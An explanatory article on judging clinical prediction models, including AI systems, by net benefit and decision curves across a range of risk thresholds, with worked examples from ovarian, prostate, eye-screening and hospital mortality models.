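# Evaluating clinical AI across decision thresholds rather than at a single cost ratio

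## From a predicted risk to a medical decision

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has a disease or will develop one. Some models are regression equations with a handful of inputs, and others apply machine learning to scans or heart tracings. Someone then has to turn that probability into an action, such as ordering a biopsy or waiting. A model is useful if patients fare better when their doctors act on its predictions than when they do not. Whether they do depends partly on how bad it is to miss a case compared with intervening unnecessarily.

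A model might predict an 8% risk of high-grade prostate cancer for a man with a raised level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker. A biopsy could find the cancer early, but it is unpleasant, and about 4% of biopsies lead to an infection. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) describes how a urologist might reason about such patients. This urologist would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer, which means doing a biopsy only if the risk is at least 10%, and so would not biopsy this man. Some colleagues use a threshold of 6% or 7% and would biopsy him. A patient who dislikes medical procedures might want a biopsy only if the risk were at least 15%. They can all accept the 8% as correct and still disagree about the biopsy, because they value an early diagnosis differently.

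### The four outcomes and the usual measures

Once a doctor has picked a risk at which to intervene, every patient falls into one of four groups. True positives have the disease and get the intervention. False positives get the intervention but don't have the disease. False negatives have the disease but don't get the intervention, and true negatives don't have the disease and don't get the intervention.

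*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports patient counts for ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour, a prevalence of 49%. At a threshold of 10%, the model produced 414 true positives, 164 false positives, 20 false negatives and 296 true negatives.

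Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag, here 296 of 460, or 64%. Calculating either one requires the true diagnosis, which nobody knows when the decision has to be made. A doctor who has the model's result needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease (414 of 578, or 72%), or the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who do not have it (296 of 316, or 94%). Predictive values change with prevalence, so if the same sensitivity and specificity held in a clinic where only 10% of the women had cancer, the positive predictive value would drop from 72% to about 23%.

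All these figures are for the 10% threshold. A lower threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against 1 minus specificity at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) measures discrimination, the model's ability to rank patients by risk. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. ADNEX reached 0.91.

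Calibration, a separate property, is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among 100 women with a predicted risk of 30%, about 30 should turn out to have cancer. ADNEX did less well on calibration, as the women had 23% more cancers in total than it predicted. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, show that calibration can get much worse while the ranking of patients and the AUC stay the same. They divide every prediction of a prostate cancer model by ten, so a man whose risk is 40% is told it is 4% and may turn down a biopsy he needs.

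### Deriving the threshold from benefit and harm

The risk at which to intervene follows from a short argument about expected utility, the average value of an action over its possible outcomes. Let p be the patient's probability of disease, B the benefit of intervening on someone who has it, and H the harm of intervening on someone who does not. The benefit comes with probability p and the harm with probability 1 − p, so intervening is the better choice when

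p × B > (1 − p) × H.

At the threshold probability t the two sides are equal and the decision-maker is indifferent. Rearranging gives

t / (1 − t) = H / B, and so t = H / (H + B).

In *Decision curve analysis revisited*, Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) present the rule that the odds at the threshold t equal harm (H) divided by benefit (B). A patient with the disease who goes without the intervention loses B, so B also measures the harm of a missed case. The cost ratio r is therefore B / H, and t = 1 / (1 + r).

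A threshold of 5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 19, so anyone who uses it treats a missed case as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary intervention. At 10% the ratio is 9, and at 20% it is 4. Doctors may find it easier to count procedures. If the intervention is a biopsy for cancer, these thresholds mean accepting up to 20, 10 and 5 biopsies for each cancer found.

Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, applied the rule to suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can travel to the lungs and kill. Habbema put short-term mortality among patients with a clot at 10% without anticoagulant drugs and 2% with them, a benefit of 8 percentage points. The drugs cause fatal bleeding in 1% of patients without a clot. The cost ratio is therefore 8, and the threshold is 1/9, or 11.1%. Because such figures are inexact, Habbema also varied the ratio from 15 to 5, which moves the threshold from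 about 6% to about 16.7%. A patient whose risk is well outside that range gets the same advice at any of these ratios. For a patient inside it, considerations other than short-term mortality matter more.

The approach is used in medicine largely because of the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, who published a cost-benefit analysis of treatment decisions in 1975. In their 1999 commentary *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi list its assumptions: a single disease that is either present or absent, an effective treatment, and a cost of treatment that falls on both the sick and the healthy. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of testing first, which gives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower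 threshold, treat without further tests above the upper one, and test and act on the result in between. In Habbema's example, a definitive scan of the veins that kills 0.2% of patients is worth doing only when the probability of a clot is between 2.5% and 80%.

B depends on how well the treatment works. The 2019 guide by Vickers and colleagues gives the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of those who take it. Someone otherwise certain to have a heart attack gains 10 percentage points and loses 1, a net benefit of 9, while someone who would never have had one loses 1. The threshold is therefore 10%. If the drug cuts the risk by a fifth instead, the net benefit rises to 19 points and the threshold falls to 5%, even though the heart attack and the side effect are still considered equally serious. If the treatment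 does not help, no predicted risk can justify it. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a 2026 review of AI in reproductive and ovarian health, cites an ovarian cancer trial in which detecting a rising blood marker earlier led to earlier chemotherapy but did not improve overall survival.

Gouvernet and colleagues also note a long-standing objection to this approach: people have a poor grasp of probabilities and find it hard to put numbers on what they value. This is a stronger objection to claims of knowing a patient's exact threshold than to the use of a rough range like Habbema's.

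### The costs hidden in accuracy, AUC and fixed cut-offs

Accuracy, the share of all patients whom a model classifies correctly, implies a view about costs, as Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) show in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*. For the ADNEX model, they estimated costs as the percentage of women who die or suffer severe illness: 95% after a missed cancer, 15% after a detected one and 5% after unnecessary surgery. Detecting a cancer therefore lowers the percentage by 80 points, which is 16 times the 5% for unnecessary surgery. This cost ratio of 16 gives a risk threshold of about 6%. They also reported the model's sensitivity and specificity at several thresholds, in a dataset where 41% of the women had cancer. The counts below convert those rates into errors per 1,000 such women.

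| Threshold | Cost ratio | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cancers | Unnecessary interventions | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 16 | 98% | 61% | 8 | 230 | 238 |
| 10% | 9 | 97% | 70% | 12 | 177 | 189 |
| 20% | 4 | 93% | 80% | 29 | 118 | 147 |
| 31% | 2.2 | 88% | 85% | 49 | 89 | 138 |
| 50% | 1 | 76% | 90% | 98 | 59 | 157 |

Accuracy depends only on the last column, so it favours 31%. Compared with the 6% threshold, that choice spares 141 women an unnecessary intervention and misses 41 more cancers, a rate of between three and four interventions avoided for each extra cancer missed. On the estimates that Wynants and colleagues started from, a missed cancer is as bad as 16 unnecessary interventions, and the exchange is a very poor one. (For a perfectly calibrated model the fewest errors would fall at 50%, where the cost ratio is 1. The 31% is particular to this dataset,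 and another sample could give a different figure.)

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives each false positive a weight of c and each false negative a weight of 1 − c, where c is the threshold that the decision-maker's costs imply. Averaged over all patients, these weights give the model's regret, the cost of its errors compared with perfect decisions. When c is one half, regret is half the error rate, so accuracy equals 1 minus twice the regret. Accuracy therefore treats a missed case and an unnecessary intervention as equally bad. In prostate screening, the paper notes, a missed cancer may mean death, while a false positive may mean treatment that causes erectile dysfunction.

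This mismatch can give an improved model a lower score. When Van Calster and colleagues adjusted ADNEX so that its risks matched the observed frequencies more closely, sensitivity at the 10% threshold rose, but specificity and accuracy fell. At a cost ratio of 9, finding more cancers can be worth the additional false positives, but accuracy gives each extra false positive the same weight as each extra cancer found.

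AUC is calculated without choosing a threshold. It measures how well a model ranks patients, and Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting it for that purpose. They also hold that no value of AUC establishes that a model is useful, since ranking ignores the consequences of errors. Averaging over every threshold does not make the measure neutral either. Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues object in a 2026 editorial, *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, that AUC treats all thresholds as equally relevant, which no physician does. Flores and colleagues, building on work by the statistician David Hand, state more precisely that, for a calibrated model, AUC averages regret over thresholds, weighting each one by how often the model produces that score. The weight given to a missed cancer then depends on the spread of the model's scores, which is unrelated to the harm a missed cancer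 does to a patient.

*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) goes further, and its author knows of no use of the ROC curve that coherently informs clinical decisions. That is probably too strong. Rousson and Zumbrunn show that the best point on the curve for a threshold t is where the slope equals the odds against disease in the population multiplied by t / (1 − t). In their data on deaths from coronary heart disease, with a prevalence of 30%, the best point has a slope of 0.58 for a threshold of 20% and 1.56 for a threshold of 40%. So a doctor can use the curve, but only with a threshold chosen beforehand.

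Researchers often derive the cut-off from the data instead, commonly by maximising the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). Van Calster and colleagues point out that this implicitly sets the threshold at the prevalence. The heart disease data support this, with a Youden cut-off of 30.6%. Using that cut-off to decide treatment implies a cost ratio of about 2.3, which reflects how common the deaths were rather than a clinician's choice.

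The conventional cut-off of 0.5 is poorly founded as a default. *Integrated nutritional–inflammatory and frailty-based model for mortality risk stratification*, a 2026 study of patients after hip fracture surgery, reports that its model identified only 12.8% of deaths within a year at 0.5. At 0.30 it identified 58.4%, but specificity fell from 95.1% to 65.5%. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) finds that a threshold of 0.5 is well justified if false positives and false negatives are equally harmful and the prediction model is correctly specified. When the harms differ, guideline panels generally choose another threshold. Colorectal cancer screening recommendations, for instance, imply a higher threshold for people aged 76 to 85 than for those aged 50 to 75.

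*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) explains that decision analysis separates the probability of an outcome from the value someone attaches to it. A fixed cut-off combines the two. Whoever builds one into software decides, perhaps without noticing, how many unnecessary interventions are worth accepting to find one case, and that decision applies to every patient the software assesses.

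The choice of cost ratio can change whether a test is recommended. In an example from Vickers and colleagues (2016), 25 of 100 men with raised PSA have high-grade cancer. Biopsying all of them finds the 25 cancers but involves 75 unnecessary biopsies. Biopsying only the men with a high level of a new blood marker finds 22 cancers and involves 50 unnecessary biopsies. Using the marker therefore avoids 25 unnecessary biopsies but misses three cancers, which is about eight biopsies avoided per cancer missed. An evaluator who assumed a cost ratio of 9 would reject the marker, and one who assumed a ratio of 4 would recommend it. Each conclusion would be right for some of the men, because they differ in how they weigh a missed cancer against an unnecessary biopsy. Net benefit puts found cases and unnecessary interventions on a single scale, so an evaluator can use it to judge a model either at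 one cost ratio or over the range that its users hold.

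## How net benefit and decision curves are calculated

Net benefit starts from the cases a model finds and subtracts a penalty for the healthy patients it flags. For n patients, of whom TP are true positives and FP are false positives at a threshold t, it is

NB(t) = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

The last factor is the odds at the threshold, which equal 1 divided by the cost ratio. At a threshold of 5%, 19 false positives therefore cancel out one true positive, and at 20% four do.

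The net benefit formula comes from the same comparison of benefit and harm as the threshold. Rousson and Zumbrunn begin with the total effect of treating everyone the model flags, which is the benefit of the intervention to the true positives minus its harm to the false positives. Doctors can rarely put absolute figures on benefit or harm, but dividing the total by the benefit means they need only the ratio of harm to benefit, which equals the odds at the threshold. Rousson and Zumbrunn trace the much older undivided version to the nineteenth-century logician Charles Peirce.

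Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, turned net benefit into a practical way to evaluate prediction models. They wanted a method that accounted for clinical consequences but needed only the data used to test the model. They calculated net benefit at many thresholds rather than one and plotted the results as a decision curve. Their first application compared models that predict whether prostate cancer has spread into the seminal vesicles, two glands beside the prostate.

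### Two models at two thresholds

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and an evaluator tests two models on all 1,000 at thresholds of 5% and 20%. The table gives invented results for both models and the two default policies.

| Threshold | Policy | Cases found | Unnecessary interventions | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Model A | 90 | 300 | 0.0742 |
| 5% | Model B | 97 | 350 | 0.0786 |
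| 5% | Treat all | 100 | 900 | 0.0526 |
| 5% | Treat none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | Model A | 70 | 80 | 0.0500 |
| 20% | Model B | 75 | 150 | 0.0375 |
| 20% | Treat all | 100 | 900 | −0.1250 |
| 20% | Treat none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For model A at 5%, the calculation is 90/1,000 − (300/1,000) × (1/19), or 0.0900 − 0.0158 = 0.0742.

Model B is better at a 5% threshold, and model A is better at 20%. At 5%, model B finds seven more cases than model A but causes 50 more unnecessary interventions, about seven for each extra case. Someone with a 5% threshold would accept up to 19, so they would prefer model B. At 20%, model B finds five more cases but causes 70 more unnecessary interventions, or 14 for each extra case. Someone with a 20% threshold would accept only four. An evaluator who tested the models only at 5% would pick model B for everyone, including people with a 20% threshold, for whom model A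 is better.

Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient. Model A's net benefit of 0.0742 is equivalent to finding 74 cases among 1,000 patients with no unnecessary interventions. The highest possible value is the prevalence, here 0.1, because a perfect model finds every case and flags nobody else. Kerr, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves*, suggest dividing net benefit by the prevalence to make it easier to judge. Model A then achieves 74% of the possible benefit at the 5% threshold and 50% at the 20% threshold.

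Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* that a 0.01 difference in net benefit between two models at the same threshold is equivalent to finding one more case per 100 people. They also warn against comparing or adding up net benefit across thresholds without further assumptions. This warning applies to any attempt to average a decision curve. The formula sets the value of a true positive to 1 at every threshold, regardless of how much the intervention is worth to people with that threshold, so Model A's lower net benefit at 20% does not mean that it does less good for people with that threshold.

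The two default policies need no model. Treat none finds no cases and causes no unnecessary interventions, so its net benefit is always zero. Treat all finds every case, and with a prevalence of P its net benefit is

P − (1 − P) × t/(1 − t).

The net benefit of treat all is close to the prevalence when the threshold is near zero, and it falls as the threshold rises, reaching zero where the threshold equals the prevalence (10% in the example). The *dca tutorial* from Memorial Sloan Kettering, the New York cancer centre where Vickers works, explains this intuitively. Without a model, the best estimate of any patient's risk is the prevalence, so a patient whose threshold equals the prevalence has no reason to prefer treat all or treat none. Treat all is therefore the stronger alternative to a model at thresholds below the prevalence, and treat none is the stronger one above it.

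### Drawing and reading the curve

To draw a decision curve, an analyst picks a threshold, counts the true and false positives among patients whose predicted risk is at or above it, and calculates net benefit, then repeats this over a range of thresholds for each model and for the two default policies. A test with only a positive or negative result can go on the same graph. Its counts stay the same at every threshold, and only the penalty for false positives changes.

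Kerr and colleagues advise reading the graph vertically, by choosing a threshold on the horizontal axis and seeing which policy has the highest net benefit there. If one model is highest over the whole range of reasonable thresholds, people can agree to use it even if they disagree about the threshold. If the curves cross, as those of models A and B must somewhere between 5% and 20%, the choice depends on the cost ratio.

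A decision curve cannot be used to choose the threshold. Kerr and colleagues explain that an analyst needs only each patient's predicted risk and outcome to draw the curve, and those data contain no information about how much good or harm the intervention does. Choosing the threshold from the curve is nevertheless a common mistake. Some researchers look for the highest point, which leads to a very low threshold because decision curves usually slope downwards. Others look for the range of thresholds where the model's net benefit most exceeds that of the default policies, and recommend intervening on patients whose risk falls in that range.

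Urologists often biopsy every man with a raised PSA, so the practical question is how many biopsies a model would avoid. In their 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues recommend restating net benefit as interventions avoided whenever treat all is the usual practice. The conversion subtracts the net benefit of treat all from that of the model and divides by the odds at the threshold. For model A at 5%, this gives (0.0742 − 0.0526) × 19 = 0.41, or 41 unnecessary interventions avoided per 100 patients. The model spares 60 healthy patients per 100 but misses one case, which offsets 19 of the 60 at this cost ratio. At the same threshold, model B avoids 49 per 100. At 20%, model A avoids 70 and model B avoids 65.

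The two scales always rank models in the same order, but the gap between models can look larger on one than on the other. At a threshold of 5%, model B's lead over model A per 100 patients is 0.4 extra cases found on one scale and 8 extra interventions avoided on the other. Rousson and Zumbrunn, who call the second scale the net benefit for the untreated, found the same effect in their heart disease data. At a threshold of 15%, a model using only cholesterol and a fuller model with six inputs looked about equal on the usual scale, but the fuller model was visibly better on the other.

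### When a model beats the default policies

A model is not worth using at a threshold where it does worse than treating everyone or treating no one. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives two conditions, each with a short proof, that determine whether this happens.

Let s be the share of patients the model flags at threshold t, and PPV the positive predictive value at that threshold. True positives then make up s × PPV of all patients, and false positives make up s × (1 − PPV). Substituting these into the formula gives

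NB(t) = s × PPV − s × (1 − PPV) × t/(1 − t) = s × (PPV − t)/(1 − t).

If the model flags anyone, s and 1 − t are both positive, so net benefit is above zero exactly when the positive predictive value exceeds the threshold. Treating no one has a net benefit of zero.

For the comparison with treat all, let e be the share of unflagged patients who have the disease. Both policies treat the flagged patients, so they differ only in what happens to the rest. There the model misses cases amounting to (1 − s) × e of all patients, and it spares (1 − s) × (1 − e) an unnecessary intervention. Its advantage over treat all is

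(1 − s) × (1 − e) × t/(1 − t) − (1 − s) × e = (1 − s) × (t − e)/(1 − t).

If the model leaves any patients unflagged, this is positive exactly when e is below t. The patients a model flags must be at high enough risk, on average, to justify the intervention, and those it doesn't flag must be at low enough risk to justify withholding it.

Model A meets both conditions at the 20% threshold. Of the 150 patients it flags, 70 (47%) have the disease, and of the 850 it does not flag, 30 (3.5%) have it. However, these conditions do not determine which of two models is better. At a 5% threshold, model A has the higher positive predictive value (23% against 22%), but model B has the higher net benefit because it flags more patients. Hoessly shows that comparing models requires subtracting the threshold from the positive predictive value and multiplying the result by the share of patients flagged.

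For a test with only positive or negative results, the conditions directly give the range of thresholds at which it is useful. In the 2016 prostate example, three of the 28 men with a low level of the new marker (10.7%) had high-grade cancer. Anyone with a threshold below 10.7% should have the biopsy regardless of the result, so the decision curve that Vickers and colleagues drew crosses the line for biopsying everyone at about 11%.

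A predictor may improve decisions over only a very narrow range of thresholds. A Memorial Sloan Kettering tutorial uses a practice dataset of 750 patients with a gene mutation that raises their risk of cancer, 14% of whom have the disease. The cancer rate is 13% among those without a family history and about 20% among those with one. Family history is a statistically significant predictor, but it improves decisions only for people whose threshold lies between those two figures. According to the tutorial, doctors should not use it alone to select patients for biopsy, because it would help some and harm others. A model that combines it with age and a new marker has the highest net benefit at all thresholds from 5% to 35%, the range treated as reasonable in the tutorial.

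A model with accurate predicted risks does no worse on average than treating everyone or treating no one, while a miscalibrated model can do worse than one of these policies. Even a model whose risks are accurate on average can do worse than one of them within a particular group. Hoessly constructs an example with 50 men, 50 women and a threshold of 50%. The model gives half of the patients a risk of 80% and the other half 20%, and both figures are correct for the population as a whole. But only 40% of the men it flags have the disease, so treating none of the men would be better than following the model. Among the women it does not flag, 60% have the disease, so treating all of the women would be better. The decision curve for the whole population does not show either problem.

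### A decision curve for an AI eye-screening system

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *RETFound-enhanced community-based fundus disease screening*, applied decision curve analysis to an AI system that screens retinal photographs for eye disease. They took RETFound, a general-purpose model that other researchers had trained on 1.6 million unlabelled retinal images, and trained it further to recognise age-related macular degeneration, diabetic retinopathy and pathological myopia, all of which can cause blindness. For this they used 6,599 labelled photographs from a community screening programme in Shanghai. They then compared the system with two commercial systems widely used in China, which they call S and Y, on 1,890 other photographs from the programme.

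| Measure | RETFound-based model | Model S | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, macular degeneration | 76.0% | 61.3% | 59.2% |
| Sensitivity, diabetic retinopathy | 95.3% | 78.9% | 71.2% |
| Sensitivity, pathological myopia | 100% | 59.6% | 72.2% |
| Specificity | 92.5% | 77.7% | 73.6% |

About 41% of the test photographs showed disease, a larger share than in the general population, so net benefit calculated directly from them would have been misleading. The researchers instead applied the measured sensitivities and specificities to a hypothetical cohort of 100,000 people, using prevalence figures for rural and urban China. The RETFound-based model had a higher net benefit than either commercial system, both for each disease and for all three together. It was the best option at thresholds from 2% to 40% in rural areas and from 4% to 71% in urban areas. Zhang and colleagues' example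 thresholds, 10% and 20%, lie well inside both ranges.

Those ranges are wide, but the calculation seems to have used one sensitivity and one specificity for each disease, which treats the system as a positive-or-negative test rather than a risk score with an adjustable threshold. If so, the upper end of each range is the positive predictive value. That would explain why it is lower in the countryside, where the diseases are rarer and a larger share of positive results are false.

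The new model also had an advantage over its competitors because its training photographs came from the same programme as the test photographs. Zhang and colleagues note that commercial systems are typically trained on the better images taken in clinics. They trained another RETFound-based model on public datasets only, and it detected diabetic retinopathy in the Shanghai photographs with a sensitivity of 82.8% and a specificity of 78.5%, not far above model S's figures. Much of the gain in net benefit may therefore come from local training data rather than from RETFound. The researchers tested the system only on stored photographs, not in a live screening programme.

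### What net benefit leaves out

The basic formula ignores any harm from obtaining the prediction. This hardly matters if a model uses information already in the patient's record, but some models need a scan or an invasive test. To account for that harm, the analyst asks how many patients one would be willing to test to find one case if the test were perfect. Vickers and colleagues (2016) gave the example of magnetic resonance imaging before a prostate biopsy, where the answer is about 30 scans. The test harm is then 1/30, or 0.033, and the analyst subtracts it from the model's net benefit at every threshold.

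The correction can reverse a conclusion. If model B required such a scan and model A did not, model B's net benefit at 5% would drop from 0.0786 to 0.0452, below that of both model A and treating everyone. An evaluator who prefers not to put a number on test harm can start from model B's original lead at 5%. That lead was 0.0044, or one extra case, net of false positives, for about every 229 patients. The evaluator can then judge whether that gain is worth doing about 229 scans.

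Net benefit is also calculated as if every flagged patient could have the intervention. Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, examined this for a model at Stanford Hospital that predicts death within 12 months. Staff talk with patients at high predicted risk about their goals of care, which is called advance care planning. The researchers simulated 5,000 days of admissions, with an average of 9.4 new patients a day. When staff could complete advance care planning with only one patient a day, the hospital obtained just under half of the benefit it would have had with no limit, and when they could complete it with five, it obtained almost all of that benefit.

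Keeping the model and its predictions unchanged, they also combined three obstacles: room for three patients a day, 10% of suitable patients ruled out for non-clinical reasons such as having declined earlier conversations, and an average of two days to finish. The benefit was then 66% of the best case. Adding an outpatient service that reached half of the patients missed through lack of capacity or early discharge raised it to 76%. Such a service added more benefit than one extra hospital place a day, however many places there were to begin with.

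An analyst can build resource limits into the calculation before anyone uses the model. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) gives formulas for the "realized net benefit", the part achievable with the available resources. In one example, a model guides admission to an intensive care unit with three free beds. Converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovers some of the lost benefit, but with a heavier penalty for false positives.

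Another simplification is that every patient with the disease benefits equally from the intervention and every patient without the disease is harmed equally. Kerr and colleagues show how this can mislead when groups have different thresholds. In their example, a population consists of two groups, one with a threshold of 40% and the other with a threshold of 60%, and two models have nearly identical decision curves for the whole population. On the overall curve, the second model's net benefit is 0.196 at 40% and 0.134 at 60%, but its true net benefit is 0.143 in the 40% group and 0.191 in the 60% group. The first model's true net benefit is 0.202 in the 40% group and 0.140 in the 60% group, so the 40% group would do better with the first model and the 60% group with the second.

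Separate decision curves for each group solve this if the groups are identifiable and large enough. By Kerr and colleagues' own reasoning, the overall curve is correct for people with different thresholds if those people have the same prevalence and the same spread of predicted risks as everyone else. Their claim that decision curves are not useful if every patient has a personal benefit and cost is therefore too strong, and it would undermine the case for evaluating models over a range of thresholds. However, people with different thresholds will often differ in prevalence or predicted risk. Older patients, for example, may face more danger from surgery and also be more likely to have the disease.

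The formula also assumes that doctors and patients act on the prediction. Vickers and colleagues acknowledge that an anxious doctor might recommend a biopsy even when the predicted risk is low. An analyst can explore the effect of such departures by assuming how often they happen. Jung and colleagues, for example, assumed that 30% of suitable patients would not go through with advance care planning, and found that just under 75% of the benefit remained. Researchers cannot calculate the real rate from a dataset of predictions and diagnoses, so they have to observe what doctors do once they have the model, in what Vickers and colleagues call impact studies.

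Net benefit does not measure whether patients end up healthier. It counts a true positive as a success because the threshold already assumes that the intervention works, and if that assumption is wrong, the whole curve is wrong too. Jung and colleagues had a similar problem when they needed a value for advance care planning. They used health spending in the six months after discharge, taken largely from a randomised trial, but acknowledged that the real aim is care that matches a patient's wishes, which spending does not capture.

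Vickers and colleagues suggest in their 2019 guide that further analysis may be unnecessary when a decision curve clearly shows no benefit. Closer results can justify a full decision analysis, with explicit estimates of each benefit, harm and cost. Those estimates must come from studies of patients, and Jung and colleagues recommend a prospective trial of the model together with the care it triggers.

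## How miscalibration, disease prevalence and sampling error change a decision curve

A decision curve comes from one set of patients, and doctors elsewhere need to know whether it would look the same for theirs. It can change because the model's predicted risks are wrong, because the disease is more or less common in the new hospital, or because the first sample was small.

### Risks that are too high or too low

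Suppose a doctor considers a missed case five times as bad as an unnecessary intervention. This cost ratio of 5 corresponds to a threshold of 16.7%, so the doctor intervenes when the predicted risk is at least 16.7%. If the model predicts twice every patient's true risk, patients with a true risk as low as 8.3% get the intervention. A threshold of 8.3% corresponds to a cost ratio of 11, so the doctor is acting as if a missed case were 11 times as bad as an unnecessary intervention.

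An invented example shows how miscalibration affects net benefit. Of 1,000 patients, 400 have a risk of 3% (12 cases), 400 have a risk of 9% (36 cases) and 200 have a risk of 26% (52 cases). Three versions of a model have the same AUC, but one gives these risks accurately, one doubles them and one halves them.

| Policy | Risks given to the three groups | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 16.7% |
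|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 3%, 9%, 26% | 0.0611 | 0.0224 |
| Risks doubled | 6%, 18%, 52% | 0.0526 | −0.0144 |
| Risks halved | 1.5%, 4.5%, 13% | 0.0442 | 0 |
| Treat all | | 0.0526 | −0.0800 |
| Treat none | | 0 | 0 |

At the 16.7% threshold, the accurate model flags only the highest-risk group. The model that doubles risks also flags the middle group, which adds 36 cases and 364 unnecessary interventions. That is about ten unnecessary interventions for each extra case, when the doctor would accept five, and treating no one would be better than using this model. At the 5% threshold, the model that halves risks leaves the middle group untreated. Of the 800 patients it does not flag, 48 (6%) have the disease, which is above the threshold, so treating everyone would be better than using this model.

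Some errors do no damage because they change no decisions. Doubling the highest group's risk from 26% to 52%, for example, leaves it above both thresholds. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* explains that net benefit is most sensitive to miscalibration near the threshold. In its data, poor calibration in some cohorts lowered each model's net benefit but had little effect on the differences between models with similar miscalibration.

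A model can do worse than treating everyone at one threshold, and worse than treating no one at a different threshold. If patients with higher scores really are at higher risk, it cannot do worse than both at the same threshold. The two conditions that Hoessly proved imply that this would happen only if the disease rate were below the threshold among flagged patients and above it among the rest, so the flagged patients would be at lower risk than the others.

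Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, simulated datasets of 500,000 patients. Models that overestimated risk sometimes had less net benefit than treating no one at thresholds above the prevalence, and models that underestimated risk sometimes had less than treating everyone at thresholds below it. An overfitted model, whose low risks are too low and whose high risks are too high, could fail in both ways. An underfitted model, whose risks are all too close to the average, lost net benefit but never did worse than the better of these two defaults, because it flags nearly everyone at low thresholds and nearly no one at high ones. Miscalibration did less harm when discrimination was good and when the threshold was near the prevalence.

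Van Calster and Vickers also give a real example. After chemotherapy for advanced testicular cancer, surgeons often remove lymph nodes that may still contain tumour, but the operation does not help if the tissue is benign. They used the records of 150 Norwegian patients to build a model that predicts benign tissue, then tested it on 315 patients in Indiana. The AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.77. The calibration slope was 0.53, where 1 is ideal and values below 1 mean the predictions are too extreme. The model did worse than treat all at thresholds up to 15% and worse than treat none between 65% and 90%.

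The upper range probably matters more in practice, because acting on the prediction means leaving the nodes in place, and most surgeons would presumably want to be fairly sure the tissue was benign first. After recalibration, the model no longer fell below either default, but Van Calster and Vickers recalibrated and evaluated it on the same 315 patients, so the improvement may be somewhat exaggerated.

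### Two prostate cancer calculators

A higher AUC does not guarantee a higher net benefit at the thresholds people use. *Prospective multi institutional study evaluating the performance of prostate cancer risk calculators* (Nam, Kattan and colleagues, 2011) compared the Sunnybrook calculator with one from the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial (PCPT) on 2,130 men who had a biopsy at one of five centres. The biopsies found cancer in 867 men (40.7%). Sunnybrook had an AUC of 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.69), against 0.61 (0.59 to 0.64) for PCPT.

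The Sunnybrook calculator had a higher net benefit than the PCPT calculator at thresholds above 30% for any cancer and above 15% for aggressive cancer. Below 30%, neither calculator added clinical benefit. According to Van Calster and Vickers, both were miscalibrated. Sunnybrook underestimated risk at thresholds below the prevalence, and over part of that range it did worse than performing a biopsy on every man. PCPT overestimated risk at thresholds above the prevalence, and over part of that range it did worse than performing no biopsies.

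Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit*, point out that few men would require a 30% risk of cancer before agreeing to a biopsy. Sunnybrook's better AUC was therefore of no benefit to a man with a threshold of 10%. The decision curves do not show why. Perhaps the calculator would have been useful with better calibration, or perhaps it ranked men too poorly to identify a group who could safely avoid a biopsy.

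### How much recalibration could gain

Millard and colleagues propose an extra line on the graph that separates these explanations. They call it the upper envelope decision curve, and it shows the highest net benefit that recalibration could achieve without any change to the model's ranking. At each threshold t, the analyst keeps the usual penalty for false positives but tries every possible cut-off k on the model's score, and plots the best result:

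NB_max(t) = the maximum over k of [TP(k)/n − (FP(k)/n) × t/(1 − t)].

In the invented example, the model that doubles risks has a net benefit of −0.0144 at the 16.7% threshold. Any cut-off above 18% and up to 52% flags only the highest-risk group, which raises net benefit to 0.0224. The gap of 0.0368 is equivalent to finding 37 more cases per 1,000 patients. The model that halves risks has the same upper envelope because it ranks the patients the same way. If the envelope barely rises above the default policies, recalibration will not help much and the model needs better predictors.

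The envelope never falls below treat all or treat none, because the possible cut-offs include one that flags everyone and one that flags nobody. A model can beat both policies and still fall well below the envelope. For this reason, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, advise checking calibration even when the decision curve looks good. They consider miscalibration harmful whenever correcting it would substantially raise net benefit.

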